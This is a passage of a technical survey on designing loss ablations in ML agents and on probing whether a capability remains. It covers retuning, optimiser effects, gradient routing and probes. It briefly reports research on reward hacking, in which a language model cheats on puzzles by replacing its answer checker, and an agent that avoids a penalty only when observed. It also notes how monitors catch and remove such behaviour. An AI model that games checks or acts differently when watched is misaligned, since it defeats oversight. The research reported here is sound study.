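Owolabi and colleagues ran a stronger test on the losses for predicting the future, with full training and 400 episodes for each version. The model succeeded 95.5 percent of the time with these losses and 89.3 percent without them. The 95 percent interval for this difference runs from about 2.6 to 9.9 points, but it covers only chance variation between episodes. Because they trained each version only once, it leaves out variation between training runs, which for ACT reached several points on a single task.

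The robot never uses the predicted camera views for planning, so the drop, if real, does not come from a loss of planning ability. The prediction losses may instead have improved the shared network that also chooses the actions. The ablation removed losses on future images, future robot states and values together, so it cannot show which of them mattered.

Scoring errors can also create a difference. When Romanova and colleagues compared two ways of feeding the user's earlier articles to the language model, an early scoring program misread some of the answers from one version. After they corrected the program, that version's measured accuracy rose from 73.0 to 77.5 percent, while the other's stayed at 83.75 percent. The gap shrank from 10.75 points to 6.25, though neither version had changed. An ablation that alters the format of a system's answers could produce a false drop in the same way.

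### Retuning after a removal

Researchers usually tune the full system and then reuse its settings for every ablation. In Tang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *PreferenceFlow*, this choice accounts for most of a dramatic drop. Their robot policy, which stays frozen, turns random noise into an action $a$ in a series of small steps. A second network scores how strongly a human would prefer each action, and the gradient of that score $F$ steers every step:

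$$a \leftarrow a + \delta\,\left(v + \lambda \nabla F\right),$$

where $v$ is the frozen policy's own proposed direction, $\delta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ is the guidance strength. One of the losses that train the scoring network penalises gradients above a certain size. Without this gradient-cap loss, the gradients can grow, and the same $\lambda$ then pushes the actions much further.

| Losses that train the scoring network | Success at the original $\lambda$ | Success at a reduced $\lambda$ |
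|---|---|---|
| All three | 90.5% | not reduced |
| Without the gradient-cap loss | 15.0% | 81.0% |
| Without the zero-gradient loss | 5.0% | 74.5% |
| Preference loss only | too unstable to run | 69.0% |

The frozen policy succeeds 69.0 percent of the time without guidance, so the guidance was doing serious harm when the success rate was 15.0 percent. Lowering $\lambda$ recovered 66 of the 75.5 points lost by removing the gradient-cap loss. The remaining 9.5 points are a better estimate of what that loss contributes, but they may still overstate it because Tang and colleagues lowered $\lambda$ only until the robot ran stably, which may not be the best value.

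The zero-gradient loss discourages guidance near actions that experts demonstrated. Removing it also removes those demonstrations from the scoring network's training, so even the retuned result reflects the absence of both the loss and its data.

*ReBRAC-v2* (Tarasov and Katzschmann, 2026) reports ablations with both original and retuned loss weights for an agent that learns from a fixed dataset, without acting in the environment. Training pushes the policy towards actions of high estimated value, while three losses keep it close to the actions in the dataset: the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the mean squared error (MSE) and the mean absolute error (MAE). Removing one of these losses changes what the policy learns from the data, but it also weakens the overall pull towards the data. To reduce this second effect, Tarasov and Katzschmann chose new weights for the remaining losses and then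 trained each variant on five new seeds. The scores are averages over six simulated tasks.

| Losses kept | Original weights | Retuned weights |
|---|---|---|
| NLL, MSE and MAE | 63.7 | not retuned |
| MSE and MAE | 53.9 | 57.7 |
| NLL and MSE | 51.7 | 57.4 |
| NLL and MAE | 49.1 | 59.7 |
| NLL only | 7.4 | 18.7 |

With the original weights, MSE seemed to be the most important of the three losses, since removing it lowered the score by 14.6 points. After retuning, removing it lowered the score by only 4.0 points, the smallest drop of the three. The retuned scores for the single removals lie within 2.3 points of each other, so the new order is uncertain too. Even after retuning, the agent with NLL alone scored 45 points below the full version, which is much stronger evidence that it needs at least one of the other two losses.

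All other settings stayed the same as for the full agent, and they can affect the score just as much. Replacing the agent's optimiser with the more common AdamW cut the average score to 22.2. But in their original search for good settings, Tarasov and Katzschmann had found competitive runs with AdamW when other settings also differed.

The agent's value networks also learn to predict the next state, although the agent never uses that prediction to choose actions. In a fixed-setting ablation, removing the prediction loss lowered the average score from 63.7 to 61.1. In the same series, removing regularisation from the policy alone lowered the average by 4.2 points, but removing it from both the policy and the value networks lowered it by only 0.7. Either the two removals partly offset each other or the scores vary by a few points by chance. If chance is the explanation, the 2.6-point drop is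 weak evidence about the prediction loss's effect.

### Side effects on optimisation

A loss's weight is a poor guide to how strongly it affects training. *Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise* (2026) compares three auxiliary losses, all with a weight of 25. When the network's predictions are still uniform, cross-entropy sends the correct output a gradient about 150 times as large as one of the alternatives does. Compared with using no auxiliary loss, cross-entropy made recognition worse at this weight but better at about a tenth of it. A researcher who tested only the larger weight would have seen the score improve after removing the loss, and might have concluded that the loss trained nothing useful.

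Switching off a loss may also change other parts of training. In *GlucoPRISM* (2026), a model of glucose measurements scored 60.57 when it trained with additional objectives at full weight and 65.85 without them. The switches for these objectives also changed the regularisation, so the difference in scores cannot be attributed to the objectives alone.

Losses can affect one another through the optimiser even if their gradients never conflict. Many training programs use gradient clipping, which shrinks the whole update if the combined gradient exceeds a length limit. Suppose the limit is 1, the main loss has a gradient of length 1, and an auxiliary loss has a gradient of length 10 at right angles to it. The combined length is $\sqrt{101}$, or about 10, so clipping shrinks the main loss's contribution to about a tenth. Deleting the auxiliary loss would let the main loss train about ten times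 faster, whatever the auxiliary loss was teaching.

Adam creates a similar link over time because it divides each step by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. Each new value commonly has a weight of 0.001 in that average. If a parameter's gradients normally have size 1, a single gradient of size 100 raises the average from 1 to about 11. The following steps are then less than a third of their normal size, and the effect takes a few thousand steps to fade.

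Hassler, Henrich and colleagues (2026), in *FoAViS*, checked whether such side effects explained a large drop in accuracy. Their network processes an image as a series of glimpses. A policy head selects the location of each glimpse, and a stop-gradient normally prevents the policy head's loss from training the rest of the network. When they removed the stop-gradient, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, fell by 36.1 points. This experiment adds a gradient, whereas a loss ablation removes one, but it raises the same question about what caused the score to change.

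The network had become worse at recognition. After the first glimpse, which is always at the centre of the image, its accuracy was 21.4 percent, compared with 52.1 percent for the normal network. It had kept much of its ability to choose where to look. Hassler and colleagues tested this by giving the policy's chosen locations to a separate, frozen network. Those locations improved the frozen network's accuracy by 1.4 points over random locations, compared with 2.5 points for the normal policy's locations.

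Clipping was also an unlikely cause. The altered network was already behind by the fourth pass through the data, at 15.3 percent against 26.9, and no clipping was recorded until the fifth. In an earlier set of runs, turning clipping off did not help. The optimiser's running averages were not unusual enough to explain the drop.

The remaining possible cause is the policy gradient itself. Once the policy had become almost certain where to look, most samples produced almost no gradient and a few produced a very large one. In the most extreme batch, the policy gradient was 140 times as large as the gradient from the recognition task. Two changes that kept the policy less certain restored ImageNet accuracy to 61.4 and 61.9 percent, compared with 61.6 percent with the stop-gradient, even though policy gradients still reached the whole network. In a test on another dataset, reducing the policy loss's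 weight tenfold only delayed the decline. Hassler and colleagues have not established which property of these rare, large gradients lowers accuracy.

How much the policy loss appears to help depends on whether the stop-gradient is present. In the main experiments, which used the stop-gradient, the network reached 68.5 percent with the policy loss and 63.7 percent when trained on random glimpses without it. With the policy loss but no stop-gradient, the network reached only about 25 percent, in shorter runs. Removing the policy loss from that version would probably raise accuracy a great deal, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that learning where to look is harmful.

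### Branches that never trained

An ablation can also leave the score unchanged because the deleted part never learned anything. Consider a branch that adds $abx$ to a network's output, where $x$ is its input and $a$ and $b$ are trainable numbers. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output, the gradients for the two numbers are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = g\,b\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = g\,a\,x.$$

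If both numbers start at zero, both gradients are zero and training changes neither number. If only $a$ starts at zero, its gradient is generally not zero, so $a$ changes, and $b$ can then start to change too.

Romanova and colleagues studied this failure in their add-on networks, where a gate and an output matrix play the roles of $a$ and $b$. Designers often start one of these factors at zero so that a new branch doesn't initially disturb the existing network. When both factors started at zero, the branch's gradient was still exactly zero after 590 training steps. The rest of the system kept learning through a parallel path, and three runs reached accuracies of 28, 61 and 56 percent. A researcher who saw only the 61 percent run might not suspect a problem. With only the matrix at zero, average accuracy was 73 percent, but these runs were too short to estimate the difference reliably.

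If a branch of the network never learned and has no effect on the agent's output, deleting it would not change the score, and neither would deleting the loss that was supposed to train it. The result would not show how useful a working branch could be. To rule this out, a researcher has to check that the branch's weights changed during training, and that the full agent has the capability before trying to remove it.

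### Losses that change something other than their target

Designers often name an auxiliary loss after the quantity it is meant to improve, but the loss may affect the score in some other way. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) examines vision-language models that use intermediate latent vectors. Auxiliary losses train these vectors to point in the same direction as targets from a teacher model, and cosine similarity measures how closely the directions match. Across five variants, those with higher similarity tended to be less accurate on a benchmark of questions about images (correlation −0.94). Two variants raised the similarity from 0.555 to about 0.77 but lost 13 points of accuracy.

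Five variants are too few to establish a general law, but a second experiment is consistent with that pattern. When the researchers corrupted the latent vectors in the trained models, the variants with higher similarity tended to benefit more. Cutting the vectors short lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points even in the most affected variant. Changing the training losses had therefore affected accuracy much more than damaging the vectors did, which suggests that the losses acted mainly on the rest of the model. The change in score from deleting one of these losses would reflect that wider effect and could not be attributed to the information in the latent vectors.

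A loss may also train its own head and leave the shared representation mostly unchanged. *Collapse, Not Invariance* (2026) tested several auxiliary losses for detecting fake speech. In all 20 trained networks, a single direction accounted for between 63 and 97 percent of the variation in the representation, and no auxiliary loss changed this basic pattern. The losses acted through an output head or a separate discriminator network, and none directly constrained how the representation varied. If deleting such a loss has no effect on the score, the loss may never have trained the representation as its designers intended.

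## Which training designs cut a component off from other signals?

To train an agent that can't predict, a researcher has to deal with every signal that could train prediction, not only the prediction loss. Besides removing that loss, researchers can block the other gradient paths or freeze, replace or delete the prediction component, but each of these also changes something else in the agent.

### Five interventions on one component

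The table compares the options for the dynamics module of the five-component agent.

| Intervention | Gradient paths that remain | Claim it can support | What else it disturbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the module's own loss weight to zero | All paths from the reward and value losses | Whether the loss helps while the other losses stay on | The balance and size of updates in every shared part |
| Put a stop-gradient between the module and the other losses | Only the path from its own loss | How well the module works with no other training signal | The encoder may lose those gradients too |
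| Freeze the module at random weights | None into its weights, though errors can pass through it to the encoder | Whether training this module matters | The rest of the network adapts to a random function |
| Replace it with a substitute of equal size | All paths, now into the substitute | Whether the module's particular computation matters, beyond its size | The substitute may be harder to train, or may learn the same function |
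| Delete it | None into the module, all into the other parts | Whether the agent needs this part | The agent loses parameters and a loss term, and its planner needs a replacement |

Removing a component and removing only its loss can affect the same agent differently. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) tests both on a robot controller with a latent world model. Removing the world model lowered the success rate by 1.35 percentage points on one set of tasks and 7.21 on another. Removing only the prediction loss lowered it by 1.10 and 5.14 points. The world model therefore still seemed to add 0.25 and 2.07 points without that loss, though the smaller figure could easily be chance. The remaining losses may have taught it something useful, or the extra parameters may have helped.

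Replacing a component with one of equal size helps rule out the possibility that extra parameters explain its effect. *Forward Dynamics Models* (2026) describes this kind of control for robot policies with a branch that predicts the future from the policy's own action features. In one variant, the branch keeps its architecture, starting weights, targets and loss weight but receives only the context, not the action features. In another, it reads the action features through a stop-gradient, so the prediction loss cannot train them. The paper notes that gradients may still flow through shared processing of the context in this second variant, so the comparison isolates only the route through the action features.

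Many agents already block some losses from training a component. In *Integrating Contrastive Learning with Dynamic Models for Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2022), for example, the value loss trains the encoder but the policy loss does not.

The position of a stop-gradient also matters. Suppose the reward and value heads of the five-component agent read the predicted latent state through a stop-gradient. Their errors then can't change the dynamics module, but they also can't reach the encoder through it. A researcher could instead compute all gradients and discard only those for the dynamics module's parameters. The encoder would then keep its full training signal, but it might compensate for the module, as in the earlier example of a frozen module.

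In *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention*, Aquino-Michaels (2026) measured how much such compensation matters in a 31-million-parameter language model. The component was a small gate that controls which text positions the model attends to. Aquino-Michaels used perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

When the whole model trained together, perplexity was 48.73 with a learned gate and 49.83 with a frozen random one, a gap of 1.10. When Aquino-Michaels froze an already trained model and varied only the gate, the gap was 9.57. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the gap shrank from 31.55 to 6.92 as the number of trainable attention layers rose from none to eight of 28, mostly because results with the random gate improved. An experimenter who freezes one module and retrains everything else may therefore greatly underestimate what the module normally learns.

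Freezing a module after it has learned can leave it outdated as the rest of the agent keeps training. *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026) fitted a world model, froze it and kept training the policy. As the policy changed, it reached states and took actions unlike those in the model's training data. A lower score in such an experiment may result from an outdated world model and provide little evidence about the value of having one.

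### Auditing the gradients

Before choosing an intervention, a researcher can list the losses that reach the component. This pseudocode does so for the dynamics module:

```
own = gradient(losses["dynamics"], dynamics_module.parameters)

for name in losses:                      # losses before weighting
    g = gradient(losses[name], dynamics_module.parameters)
    if g is None:
        print(name, "no gradient path")
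    else:
        print(name, weight[name] * length(g), cosine(g, own))
```

The length of each loss's gradient shows how strongly that loss pulls on the module. Its cosine with the dynamics loss's gradient shows whether the two pull in the same direction (near 1), unrelated directions (near 0) or opposite directions (near −1). A loss may have a path to the module and still give a zero gradient on a particular batch, for instance because a KL loss has fallen below its floor, so the audit should cover many batches from several stages of training.

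In the two-variable example, with all weights starting at zero, the dynamics gradient has entries of −0.5 for $D_{11}$ and −0.8 for $D_{22}$, so its length is 0.94. The reward gradient has a single nonzero entry, −1 for $D_{11}$, so the reward loss gives no gradient to the second row of the matrix, which has to predict $s_2$. The audit would report a reward gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 0.53, which might wrongly suggest that the reward loss can replace the dynamics loss. Computing these figures separately for each output would reveal the missing gradient.

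Aquino-Michaels describes a missing gradient path that is easy to overlook. One version of the gate keeps exactly the 64 highest-scoring positions, and this selection passes no gradient back to the scores. Perplexity was 71.22 with the supposedly trainable gate and 71.24 with a frozen random one.

An audit of this kind detects only gradients. It misses the effect of other losses on the training data, as well as weight decay, which shrinks weights at every step even if no loss reaches them. Comparing the module's weights before and after a stretch of training reveals the weight decay.

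### Crossing two interventions

A two-by-two design can separate what a loss contributes from what the other losses contribute in its absence. The researcher trains four versions of the agent, with the target loss on or off and gradients from the other losses either allowed into the component or blocked. The scores below are invented.

| | Other gradients open | Other gradients blocked |
|---|---|---|
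| Dynamics loss on | 90 | 80 |
| Dynamics loss off | 84 | 40 |

An ordinary loss ablation compares 90 with 84 and reports that the dynamics loss is worth 6 points. With the other gradients blocked, the same loss is worth 40. The difference between these two effects is the interaction:

$$(80 - 40) - (90 - 84) = 34.$$

The columns show the same pattern. Opening the other gradients adds 10 points if the dynamics loss is on and 44 if it is off. Each signal adds much less when the other is present, as we would expect if either can train the module well enough for the task. An interaction near zero would suggest that the signals contribute separately, and a negative one would suggest that each works better with the other.

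Neither the 6-point gap nor the 40-point gap measures the value of being able to predict. The 6-point gap may be between two agents that both predict well. The 40-point gap is between two agents that have both lost the reward and value gradients, so it applies to a design that few people would use. Blocking those gradients may also have removed useful features unrelated to prediction, which the dynamics loss may have partly replaced. Even the agent that scored 40 may retain some ability to predict, so all four agents need a manipulation check.

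The interaction also depends on the scoring scale. If no agent can score above 90, that ceiling could reduce the measured benefit of the dynamics loss when the other gradients are open. Estimating an interaction also takes more training runs than estimating a simple difference, because it combines the errors of four averages instead of two. With five runs per version and a standard deviation of 10 points between runs, the 95 percent interval for the interaction is about 34 ± 19 points. The interval for the ordinary ablation is about 6 ± 13 points, so the ablation alone could not show that the loss had any effect.

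*GOLeWM* (2026) contains a real example close to this design. Its world model represents a scene as a set of slots, and a planner uses it to push a T-shaped block into place. The researchers removed a predictor of the whole scene, and separately blocked prediction gradients through the slots that supply context. (In the open condition, these gradients flowed at a tenth of their usual strength.)

| | Context gradients open | Context gradients blocked |
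|---|---|---|
| With global predictor | 98.3% | 97.7% |
| Without global predictor | 56.0% | 25.7% |

Blocking the gradients appears harmless in the full agent but lowers success by 30.3 points when the global predictor is removed. Without SIGReg, a loss that discourages collapsed representations, blocking them instead raised success from 1.3 to 16.0 percent. The gradients can therefore compensate for a missing global predictor but worsen the effect of removing SIGReg. Each variant was trained only once, however, so some of these differences may come from the random seed.

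The effect of blocking a gradient path can also depend on the task. *MA-JEPA* (2026) varies two paths into the features that each agent in a team uses to choose its actions. One carries errors in predicted rewards and other outcomes, and the other errors in predicted latent states. In one battle scenario, blocking the latent-state errors lowered performance and blocking the outcome errors raised it. In another, blocking the latent-state errors raised performance, while blocking the outcome errors lowered average performance and made results vary much more between seeds.

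### One loss, two destinations

Researchers can also leave a loss on and choose which components it trains. *Accelerating Representation Learning with View-Consistent Dynamics in Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wang and Chen, 2022) does this for an agent that learns from images. The agent crops each image two ways. A prediction loss compares the predicted next state with the encoding of the real one, and a consistency loss requires both crops to lead to the same prediction.

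By default, each loss trains both the encoder and the dynamics model. Huang and colleagues blocked one path at a time and averaged the scores over six simulated control tasks with five seeds each. They kept the reinforcement-learning loss on throughout.

| Version | Prediction loss trains | Consistency loss trains | Score relative to base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Encoder and dynamics | Neither | 0 |
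| Consistency loss blocked from the encoder | Encoder and dynamics | Dynamics | +12.1% |
| Full agent | Encoder and dynamics | Encoder and dynamics | +23.1% |
| Prediction loss blocked from the encoder | Dynamics | Encoder and dynamics | −16.8% |

A plain ablation of the consistency loss would have shown only the total gain of 23.1 percent. The extra versions show that about half of that gain remains when the loss trains only the dynamics model. Letting the loss train the encoder as well added the other 11.0 points. Huang and colleagues cite the 23.1 percent when they attribute the main gain to the encoder, but that figure includes the benefit to the dynamics model.

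They also take the poor result in the last row as evidence that an accurate dynamics model matters. But in that version both losses still trained the dynamics model, while the encoder no longer learned from prediction errors. More likely, consistency is a poor training signal for an encoder that gets no gradients from prediction. A complete design would also need a version in which the consistency loss trains only the encoder, and versions that also block the reinforcement-learning loss.

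### Gradient routing

The designs so far try to keep a capability from developing. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let a network learn the capability but confine the learning to a chosen region, so that they can delete the region later. The method has four steps:

1. The designer labels some of the training data that teaches the unwanted capability and reserves a region of the network for it, often by adding new units.
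2. Each training example comes with a mask that scales the gradients along chosen connections. For labelled examples, the mask blocks or reduces updates outside the reserved region.
3. Training continues on all the data, including unlabelled examples of the same capability.
4. The designer deletes the reserved region and, if necessary, briefly retrains what is left.

For a layer with output $a$ and mask $m$, the masked output is

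$$m\,a + (1-m)\,\mathrm{sg}(a),$$

where sg is a stop-gradient. Its value is always $a$, so the mask has no effect on what the network computes. The gradient passes unchanged if $m$ is 1 and stops if $m$ is 0.

Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into a 32-number code and reconstruct them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the code and 5 to 9 to the other, and penalized large values in the code. A separate decoder that read only the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9, but it produced nearly the same image for all the other digits. Leaving one group of digits out of the training data had much less effect, since a network trained on only the other group could still reconstruct the missing digits well.

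The third step relies on an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once labelled examples have built useful features in the reserved region, those features also reduce the network's errors on similar unlabelled examples, so training does less to build the same features elsewhere. This can happen only if the reserved region takes part in processing the unlabelled data.

One test of gradient routing used a language model with 28 million parameters, trained on children's stories, and tried to remove its ability to predict stories that mention forests or trees. When only some of these stories were labelled, gradient routing removed more of the ability than training without the labelled stories did, and the advantage persisted after retraining on 64 forest or tree stories. Gradient routing also made the model worse at predicting other stories, especially when more data was routed. When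 all the forest and tree stories were labelled, leaving them out of training made the ability hardest to restore by retraining.

They also routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting the reserved units initially raised prediction loss by 1.687 on virology texts and by 1.939 on ordinary web text. After 32 steps of training on web text and up to 20 on two virology texts, the remaining increases were 0.182 on virology texts and 0.032 on web text. This suggests that the deletion removed some virology knowledge in particular, but the two kinds of text did not get equal retraining, and two virology examples repeated many times may have been too little to restore the knowledge.

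In a reinforcement-learning test, an agent moved around a small grid containing a diamond and a ghost. The designers wanted it to reach the diamond but could see which square it had reached in only some episodes. In those episodes, they sent the gradients to one of two modules, depending on the square. After training, they used only the diamond module. With 5 percent of squares observed, this agent did about as well as agents trained by the other methods with six times as much observation, and it still had some success at 1 percent. An agent trained instead with a penalty for observed visits to the ghost learned to avoid the ghost only when the designers could see.

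Later work has improved the masks. Blocking the gradient at a layer's output also changes the gradients of earlier layers, and the weights that take that output as input can still learn. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instead compute the gradients normally and discard those for parameters outside the reserved region. They trained a model on English and Spanish stories and then deleted the region reserved for Spanish. When a fifth of the Spanish data was unlabelled, the rest of the network learned about as much Spanish from 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would from 965,000, less than 1 percent of that number.

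Shilov and colleagues removed knowledge of biology from a larger model. Restoring it took 350 steps of retraining, as many as for a model trained without biology and related subjects. When a standard unlearning method was applied to a finished model, restoring the knowledge took 50 steps. Their approach made general training about 5 percent less efficient. Unlabelled Spanish text produced larger gradients in the reserved region than English text did, as absorption predicts. But the remaining parameters received gradients of similar size from both languages, so gradient size alone does not explain why they learned so little Spanish.

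In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave each sensitive subject its own removable module. With only half the data labelled, a model without the relevant modules did as well on the removed subjects as a standard model after 60 percent of its training. A model trained with the labelled data filtered out did as well as the standard model after 85 percent. With complete labels, the method performed close to filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though the two largest sizes had one run each. They attribute the advantage with incomplete labels to absorption but have not tested that explanation directly.

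Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of routing from that of deletion in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on number puzzles that it could also solve by cheating, for example by replacing the program that checks its answer. When a monitor caught one kind of cheating, the gradients updated only a set of added units, which were later deleted. Before deletion, the model used this kind of cheating in up to 38 percent of attempts. Deleting the units reduced all cheating to nearly zero. In a control with the same added units and the same deletion but no routing, the model still cheated in about 22 percent of attempts.

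This is strong evidence that the routing determined where the model learned to cheat. It is weaker evidence about absorption, because the kinds of cheating the monitor could not detect never emerged during training. Ward and colleagues also warn that the disposable units may learn skills the main task needs, in which case deleting them would remove those skills too.

*Memorization Sinks* (2025) reports that routing repeated texts to one set of neurons and all other texts to another made a model perform worse than a standard one, even before any neurons were deleted. Deleting the neurons for repeated texts did more damage the longer the model had trained. The paper concludes that a network needs some neurons that learn from all the data. An agent's world model may have a similar problem, since each transition can teach it about both the next state and the reward. The masks would then have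 to separate losses instead of examples, and features used to predict both might not separate cleanly.

### Removing an aid gradually

All these designs fix, at the start of training, which signals a component will receive. Withdrawing a signal partway through can lead to a very different network. In *Training Trajectories Determine Circuit Removability in Annealable Soft-Prior Transformers*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this with small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The networks had to recall which value in a list belonged to a given key. A built-in aid, a learned bias towards certain relative positions, helped them find it. The aid is part of the network's computation and not a loss, but removing it raises the similar question of whether a network can manage without something that helped it learn.

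In the main experiment, the aid ran at half strength for 600 steps, faded to zero over the next 450 and stayed off until step 3,600. The table gives accuracy with the aid off, averaged over five seeds.

| Use of the aid during training | Accuracy without the aid |
|---|---|
| Gradual fade, steps 600 to 1,050 | 73.4% |
| Abrupt switch-off at step 1,050 | 29.3% |
| Abrupt switch-off at step 600 | 9.7% |
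| On throughout, then 2,550 steps without it | 17.8% |
| On throughout | 9.5% |
| Never on | 9.1% |

The gradual fade and the switch at step 1,050 gave the networks equal time without the aid, so extra practice cannot explain the difference. In three networks that Yang and colleagues examined in detail, the parts responsible for recall became important only after the aid had reached zero.

The gradual fade shows that the network can do the task without the aid, but needed it to learn. The last row corresponds to a standard loss ablation, in which the agent never has the signal, and a researcher who saw only that row might conclude that the network can't do the task unaided. On a different task, fitting a linear function from examples, networks that had never used the aid did almost as well as those that had lost it gradually (losses of 0.0722 and 0.0646, respectively). The advantage of fading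 therefore depends on how hard the task is to learn unaided, and it may not carry over to larger networks.

Abruptly removing an auxiliary loss did no obvious harm in one experiment. *A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) trained agents to defend a computer network, with a loss that pulled their choices towards a teacher's recommendations. One version reduced the loss by 25 percent per training interval, and another removed it completely after three intervals. Both matched the teacher by about episode 20, while an agent trained without the loss took about 110 episodes. The manner of removal may have mattered so little because agents could learn this task without the loss, only more slowly.

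## How can one measure whether the capability is still there?

One can check for the capability after a loss ablation by computing the deleted loss without training on it, but this loss can be high even if the dynamics module predicts well. The module's output may have changed scale, as it did in the two-variable example. In some agents, no other loss trained the output head, so the deleted loss mainly reflects the head's random weights.

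The prediction error can also be small when the module predicts nothing useful. Each agent's error is measured in that agent's own latent space, so halving every latent state cuts the squared error to a quarter, and a collapsed encoder can bring it to zero.

In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) instead use an $R^2$, which does not depend on scale. They run the dynamics module forward for many steps and compare its predictions with the latent states the encoder computes from the real observations. Because uninformative latent states can still be easy to predict, they also train a decoder to recover the simulator's true state, such as a pole's angle and speed, from the latent state.

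A decoder applied to the encoder's output tests only the encoder. In one test, a planner used the true simulator of a cart-pole system with noise added to its transitions, and the reward fell even though the current state remained perfectly decodable. To test prediction, an experimenter has to decode the later state from the dynamics module's output. The decoded state should be more accurate than a forecast that nothing changes, which can be quite accurate over short intervals. The test data should also include actions that the agent seldom takes, since MuZero's model was most accurate for familiar ones.

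The tests that follow run roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest, though each can detect something the others miss.

### Fitting a new probe

Fitting a new probe to the ablated agent solves the problem of scale, because the probe learns whatever format the agent uses. The experimenter freezes the agent, records its activations alongside the true states, fits the probe on some episodes and tests it on others. A high score may still come more from the input or the probe than from what the agent learned, so the experiment needs several controls.

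The most important control is an untrained network. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed two variables through a fixed random transformation and then through a small network. Once the network had about 100 hidden units, a linear probe recovered both variables almost perfectly, whether or not the network had been trained. Trained and untrained networks differed only when they reversed the probe and predicted the activations from the variables. With 1,024 units, the variables explained 99 percent of the variation in a network trained with strong weight decay, but about 20 percent in an untrained one.

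*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) applied several controls to IRIS, a world model that simulates Atari games. The table gives the $R^2$ of linear probes on Breakout.

| What the probe was fitted to | Ball's horizontal position | Paddle's position |
|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.9994 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | 0.9989 |
| Random model | −1.21 | −1.14 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.53 |

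A probe can read the paddle's position directly from the pixels, so the near-perfect paddle score is almost no evidence of what IRIS learned. The ball score is better evidence, but most of the information about the ball's position was already present in the part of IRIS that compresses each image, which scored 0.83. The part that predicts what happens next added only 0.02. The scores far below zero suggest that the control probes overfitted, so a better-tuned probe might find more information in the random model.

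The shuffled-label control pairs each activation with the true value from another frame. If a probe still scores well, either it is memorising its data or the test data overlaps with the training data.

Every agent in a comparison also needs the same probing procedure. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) describes two training runs of a world model. In the training logs, the runs differed by about five points in how well a probe could read the agent's position. Under one shared procedure, the encoders scored 0.9977 and 0.9971. The probes in the logs had used far fewer samples than this procedure did.

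### Old probes on new agents

A probe fitted to the full agent may not transfer to the ablated agent, so its failure there would be little evidence that the capability is gone. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), which used small language models trained on invented stories, probes fitted to one training run recovered nothing from a run with a different seed in any of the six pairs tested. Probes fitted partway through a run fell to near chance after 1,500 more training steps.

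The information was still there, but arranged differently. Dingeto fitted a linear map with an offset from one model's activations to the other's, using about 7,000 pairs and no labels. This restored the probes' accuracy in all nine cases. Rotation alone recovered only about half of it.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found similar drift in models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning with small add-on weights noticeably damaged 43 percent of the existing probes, while storing the weights at lower precision damaged only about 2 percent. A similar realignment repaired all 111 cases that needed it. An ablated agent comes from a separate training run, so its probes always need refitting.

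Dingeto also ran an experiment in which the information did disappear. Dingeto first trained a language model with 160 million parameters using an auxiliary loss that kept 64 chosen words readable from one of its layers, then dropped that loss, continued training with the ordinary language-modelling loss and fitted new probes at each checkpoint. Accuracy at identifying the word eight positions back fell from 99 to 32 percent within 250 steps, and to 17 percent after 2,000. A model that had never had the auxiliary loss scored between 12 and 15 percent. When the auxiliary loss was instead applied on every tenth step, accuracy stayed at 89 percent.

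This loss ablation includes a proper manipulation check, but each condition was run only once. Drift cannot explain the decline, because the probes were new each time. The remaining loss evidently did little to keep these words readable.

### Weak decodability, strong decodability and steerability

Even a well-controlled probe can pick up something that merely correlates with its target. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, separate three claims about a feature inside a robot policy:

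- It is weakly decodable if a linear probe can read it on new data of the same kind as the training data.
- It is strongly decodable if the same probe still gives the right answer when the experimenter changes the inputs on which the feature depends.
- It is steerable if changing the feature inside the network makes the policy act as though the inputs had changed.

$\pi_{0.5}$ is a policy that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. A probe on the first layer of its language model predicted the fraction of the task still to be done, from 1 at the start to 0 at completion, with an $R^2$ of 0.95. But replacing the object in the instruction, for example "pear" with "apple", hardly changed the probe's output. The probe probably predicted progress from the images, regardless of the task in the instruction.

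They then trained a second probe on a deeper layer, adding examples with altered instructions labelled as no progress. This probe did respond to the instruction, but its $R^2$ on ordinary data fell to 0.33. Because its training data included the same kind of altered instructions used to test it, this is weaker evidence than their definition of strong decodability requires.

To test steerability, they shifted the activation $z$ along the probe's weight vector $w$:

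$$\tilde z = z + \frac{\Delta}{\|w\|^2}\,w.$$

A linear probe returns $w^\top z + b$, so shifting the activations $z$ along $w$ by the right distance changes its output by exactly $\Delta$. Bhardwaj and colleagues shifted the first layer's activations so that the probe's output corresponded to the robot being 20 percent further along in the task. The outputs of probes on later layers did not change, and the policy's actions did not become more like those from later in the task. Progress could therefore be decoded from the activations, but this edit did not steer the policy. The test used only one direction, one layer and one size of shift, so another edit might have worked.

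To test a dynamics module, an experimenter can keep the state fixed, supply an action the agent would not normally choose, and check whether the decoded next state changes as it does in the simulator. A probe that has learned only where the agent usually goes next will fail this test.

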